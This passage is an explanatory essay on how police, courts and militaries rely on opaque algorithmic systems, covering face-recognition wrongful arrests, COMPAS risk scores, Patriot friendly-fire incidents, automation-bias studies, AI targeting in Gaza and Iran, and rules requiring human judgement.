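Police forces usually say that a match is only a lead that officers must confirm by other means. In several of these cases they used a photo line-up, which is weak evidence after a face search. The program looks for somebody who resembles the culprit, and a witness then does the same. The ACLU adds that officers choose the other photographs for their resemblance to the suspect, not to the culprit. A witness who picks the suspect may therefore be repeating the program's mistake. In 2023, after a face search, the victim of a carjacking in Detroit picked Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, from a line-up. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge dismissed Woodruff's claim because her lawyer had not shown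 that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest.

The 15 known cases are a minimum. Richardson and Lipps had records showing they were somewhere else, but an innocent person who was at home alone near the scene would have no such proof and might go to prison without anyone discovering the mistake. Police had run about 2 million searches with one company's software, Clearview, by June 2024, but that number doesn't help in calculating an error rate because most searches do not lead to an arrest. Sometimes officers do not tell the court about the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* describes detectives in Cleveland who left it out of their search warrant application. A judge excluded the resulting evidence in January 2025, and prosecutors appealed.

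### Risk scores in court

Courts provide the nearest evidence on how officials use scores about individuals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence before Wisconsin's highest court because the judge had seen his COMPAS risk score, which came from a secret formula he could not contest. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine the sentence, and required a written warning about its limitations. Both this rule and a police policy of treating a match only as a lead rely on officials to give the result the right weight once they have seen it.

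*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. Individuals were right about 63% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and groups of 20 voting together 67%. Participants learned after each prediction whether they were right, which judges rarely do. In a 2020 follow-up by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, people who got no such feedback did worse than algorithms. Both studies used new arrests as the outcome, so they could not count undetected crimes.

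Judges can overrule a score, but their mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can partly solve this problem when courts assign cases to judges in rotation. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend or miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra ten people account for six of the failures. Their 60% failure rate suggests what about half of the 20 defendants jailed by the strict judge would have done if released.

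Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) used a more elaborate version of this method in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When bail judges overruled an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Letting officials overrule a score therefore does not guarantee fewer mistakes, even when they have information that the algorithm lacks.

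### The case for scores

Hidden influences affect the decisions of police officers and judges, as they do those of people in general, according to the double-standard argument. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff, examined street stops in New York in which officers said they suspected someone of carrying a weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the information available beforehand implied less than a 1% chance of finding one. Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be stopped on such weak grounds. Goel, Rao and Shroff calculated that police could have found most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to succeed.

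No officer could have explained that pattern by describing a hunch. The researchers found it only because officers had to record their reasons and the results. A score makes such records easier to keep. An auditor can run a case through a program again with one fact changed, or recalculate thousands of old ratings, but can't do either with an officer's intuition. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar practical case for VioGén, saying that nobody believes abused women would be better off without it.

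Outsiders can audit a score only if its owner lets them. Spain's ministry did not, and 37 of the 38 places in The Markup's investigation could not or would not provide enough data. The New York study had weapons data only for people officers had stopped, so it is better evidence about bad stops than about who else police should have searched.

### The person who did not choose the system

A patient who accepts a diagnosis relies on whatever produced it. When police stop someone because a program reported a match, the officer is the one relying on the program, but the suspect suffers if the match is wrong. An average error rate gives her little reason to accept that risk, since quick arrests mostly benefit other people. She could reasonably rely on the police only if they told her about the match, looked for evidence that did not depend on it, and compensated her if they were wrong.

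American courts provide some of this protection. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective proceed. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Osorio spent two weeks in jail in January 2025 over a bad cheque, although he had been working in Nebraska when someone presented it in Kentucky. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume Osorio's account was true.

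The European Union sets limits in advance. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover predictions about places, or tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and normally need prior authorisation. For searches of recorded images, the Act forbids basing a decision that harms someone solely on a match, but the EU has postponed this rule and the other requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027. Those requirements will also cover tools like VioGén that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim.

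Britain has relied mainly on general laws on human rights, data protection and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a specific legal framework.

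American rules vary by city. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Detroit no longer allows arrests based solely on a face match or on a line-up produced from one. In its reply to Lipps's lawsuit, Fargo admitted that it had no written policy and gave its officers no training of its own. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city denies that the police broke the law and suggests that any fault may lie with other parties or with Lipps herself.

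## Military decisions, where there is little time to check

Unlike a mistaken arrest, a mistaken strike can rarely be corrected afterwards. Wood considers war the hardest case for opaque AI, because soldiers have little time and often cannot get outside information or help. Armies also have few chances to test a system in real combat before they depend on it, and an enemy will try to make the test results useless. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a program to detect approaching marines, then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

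### The Patriot and the Tornado

The best-documented failures involve an older technology, the American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. Engineers wrote the rules it uses to classify what its radar detects, so it is not opaque in the way a neural network is. But the crews who used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq knew little about when those rules would fail, which left them in much the same position as users of an opaque system.

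In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

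The British inquiry found many contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's automatic reply had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

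The crew checked the computer's answer against the lack of a reply, but this added little because the computer had already counted that as one of the signs of a hostile missile. Like the radiologist who counts the same shadow twice, the crew treated one piece of evidence as two. They needed information from another source, such as a headquarters that knew which aircraft were on their way home.

### A second look that fired the missile

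After the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference made the system report a missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

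The launch therefore did depend on a person, but he did not realise he was making the decision. An Army board still recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. In the Tornado case, US investigators found no negligence and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

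### Why the crews deferred

The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army overconfident. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training never included this information. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The system was thus opaque to its crews partly because the Army had not told them what others in the organisation knew.

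Even a well-trained crew would have found the job difficult. A general described it to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are poor at staying alert for rare failures, and they get worse at it when the system has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

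The crews also misjudged how likely an alarm was to be right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Suppose the system mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. It will raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms will be wrong. Two of the 11 actual engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft.

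The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But with only nine engagements, even a perfect record does not rule out a failure rate of 28%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. The board also said that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents had happened.

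It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, suggested restricting what the system could shoot at. "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" he asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, noting that almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. After the second incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that crews often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, and that luckily no more missiles came.

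The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. Systems other than the Patriot have also been involved in such mistakes. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

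### Who defers to a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random.

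People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The figure rose to 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that they learn its limits as their knowledge grows.

However, many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers, since on average they had got only 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than guessing. The results for the most knowledgeable people are also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both of the factual questions about AI correctly.

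Kahn and her colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original experiment. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, which made almost no difference to the civilians. An army would want this, because the cadets relied more on advice when they had better reason to trust it.

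It is less clear that the cadets' training was responsible. They got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed less help. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI. Unlike the Patriot crew, the cadets did not believe that a missile was about to hit them.

### DARPA's two programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, hoped that explanations would give soldiers a better basis for relying on AI systems. David Gunning, who started its explainable AI programme, told Knight in 2017 that intelligence analysts needed help understanding the systems' recommendations because the systems produce many false alarms.

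The programme ended in 2021, and Gunning and three colleagues reviewed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*. They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. They concluded that no single method would suit everyone.

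Researchers on the DARPA projects reported that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found nearly the opposite on two of their three tasks. The DARPA projects used many methods and tasks, so both results may be right for the cases the researchers studied. The effort of reading explanations matters more in combat, because a crew with one minute cannot use half of it to read. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which Air Force pilots worried that they would be unable to interpret an AI's reasons and that this would cause confusion and conflict within the team.

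DARPA's later programme, In the Moment, deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as which casualties to treat first after an attack. Because there is no agreed right answer to score a system against, researchers test whether people are more willing to delegate the decision to a system that shares their priorities. According to Keswani and colleagues, Summerville and co-authors (2025) found that both military triage experts and people recruited online were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they thought made medical decisions as they would.

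A medic who shares a system's priorities can better predict what it will do. But two medics with opposite priorities would each prefer the system that agreed with them, so their willingness to delegate does not show that either system is good. A medic could also be wrong to think that a system shares his priorities. It may match his decisions in ten practice cases for other reasons and then decide the next one differently.

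### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. He wrote that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence (quoted in Longreads, 2024). One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was a man. The army knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites a Guardian report that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets.

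The Israeli military disputed part of this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military confirmed its intelligence officers used AI but said the output was only advisory and people made the key decisions. Nover adds that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later press report, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

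The military's use of AI in this work is therefore the only undisputed point. The error rate and the 20-second figure come from anonymous officers, and no independent evidence confirms either. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the same officers' account, which does not make it more certain.

If the 10% figure were correct and applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could have caught only the errors where Lavender had marked a woman. The reports give no error rate for officers working without Lavender, so there is no way to tell from them whether it was worse. The 10% figure would also be hard to check after a strike, because there may be no way to establish whether the dead man was a militant.

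If Kahn and colleagues are right about the level of confidence, responsibility is easier to assign. A commander who accepts less certainty puts more people on the list, including more innocent ones, just as a bank that raises its cut-off for risk lends to more people who will default. The commander can change how many innocent people are listed, which an officer reviewing a single name cannot do.

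The United States uses a system called Maven to combine data and help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe a unit in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. These figures don't measure how often the targets were correct. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more of them. Kahn and colleagues say such systems helped the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

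### Whether a person's approval is enough

Many critics of military AI argue that a person who cannot assess a system's output exercises no judgement by approving it. Hawley's experience supports this argument. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", and he doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of a complex machine. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, covers the Patriot incidents and three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. As its title suggests, a human operator may have control in name only. The operator can still be blamed, as the officer in the F/A-18 case nearly was.

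Others reply that frightened people make terrible mistakes on their own. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Hawley also accepts that a system should run almost by itself when many missiles arrive at once, because people trying to control it closely could be overwhelmed.

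The second argument is strongest for narrow tasks such as stopping missiles. Speed and path are real signs of a missile, and an army can test the system on practice targets. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether a man is a militant. The signs are uncertain and feedback is scarce, so the task meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a hunch. This applies to a program's output as well as an officer's judgement. Arkin's point about fear also depends on the information people get from the machine. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence because their own system had indicated that a missile was coming.

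Wood adds that a system can be good at hitting targets but bad at holding fire when it should. It could find and strike enemy vehicles every time without checking whether civilians were nearby. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If testers counted only the vehicles hit, this system would have a perfect record, and a system that held back to protect civilians would look less reliable.

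### Rules for human judgement

American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. The policy, Directive 3000.09, which the defence department revised in 2023, also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" covers both a missile defence system that fires in seconds and a strike that officers plan for days, but it does not specify how much an operator must understand. Hawley reports that an earlier requirement for "positive human control" had little effect because nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice the Army could meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

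Governments are still negotiating international rules. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a group of experts is due to report to a conference in November 2026. The group's draft of May 2025 called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A separate, legally non-binding political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people to understand what their systems can and cannot do.

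In early 2026 the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of the company's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department held that the law and its own policies should settle such questions, not a supplier. It declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company challenged this in court. A company may know more than an army about where its models fail, but the army is responsible for the deaths it causes when it uses them.
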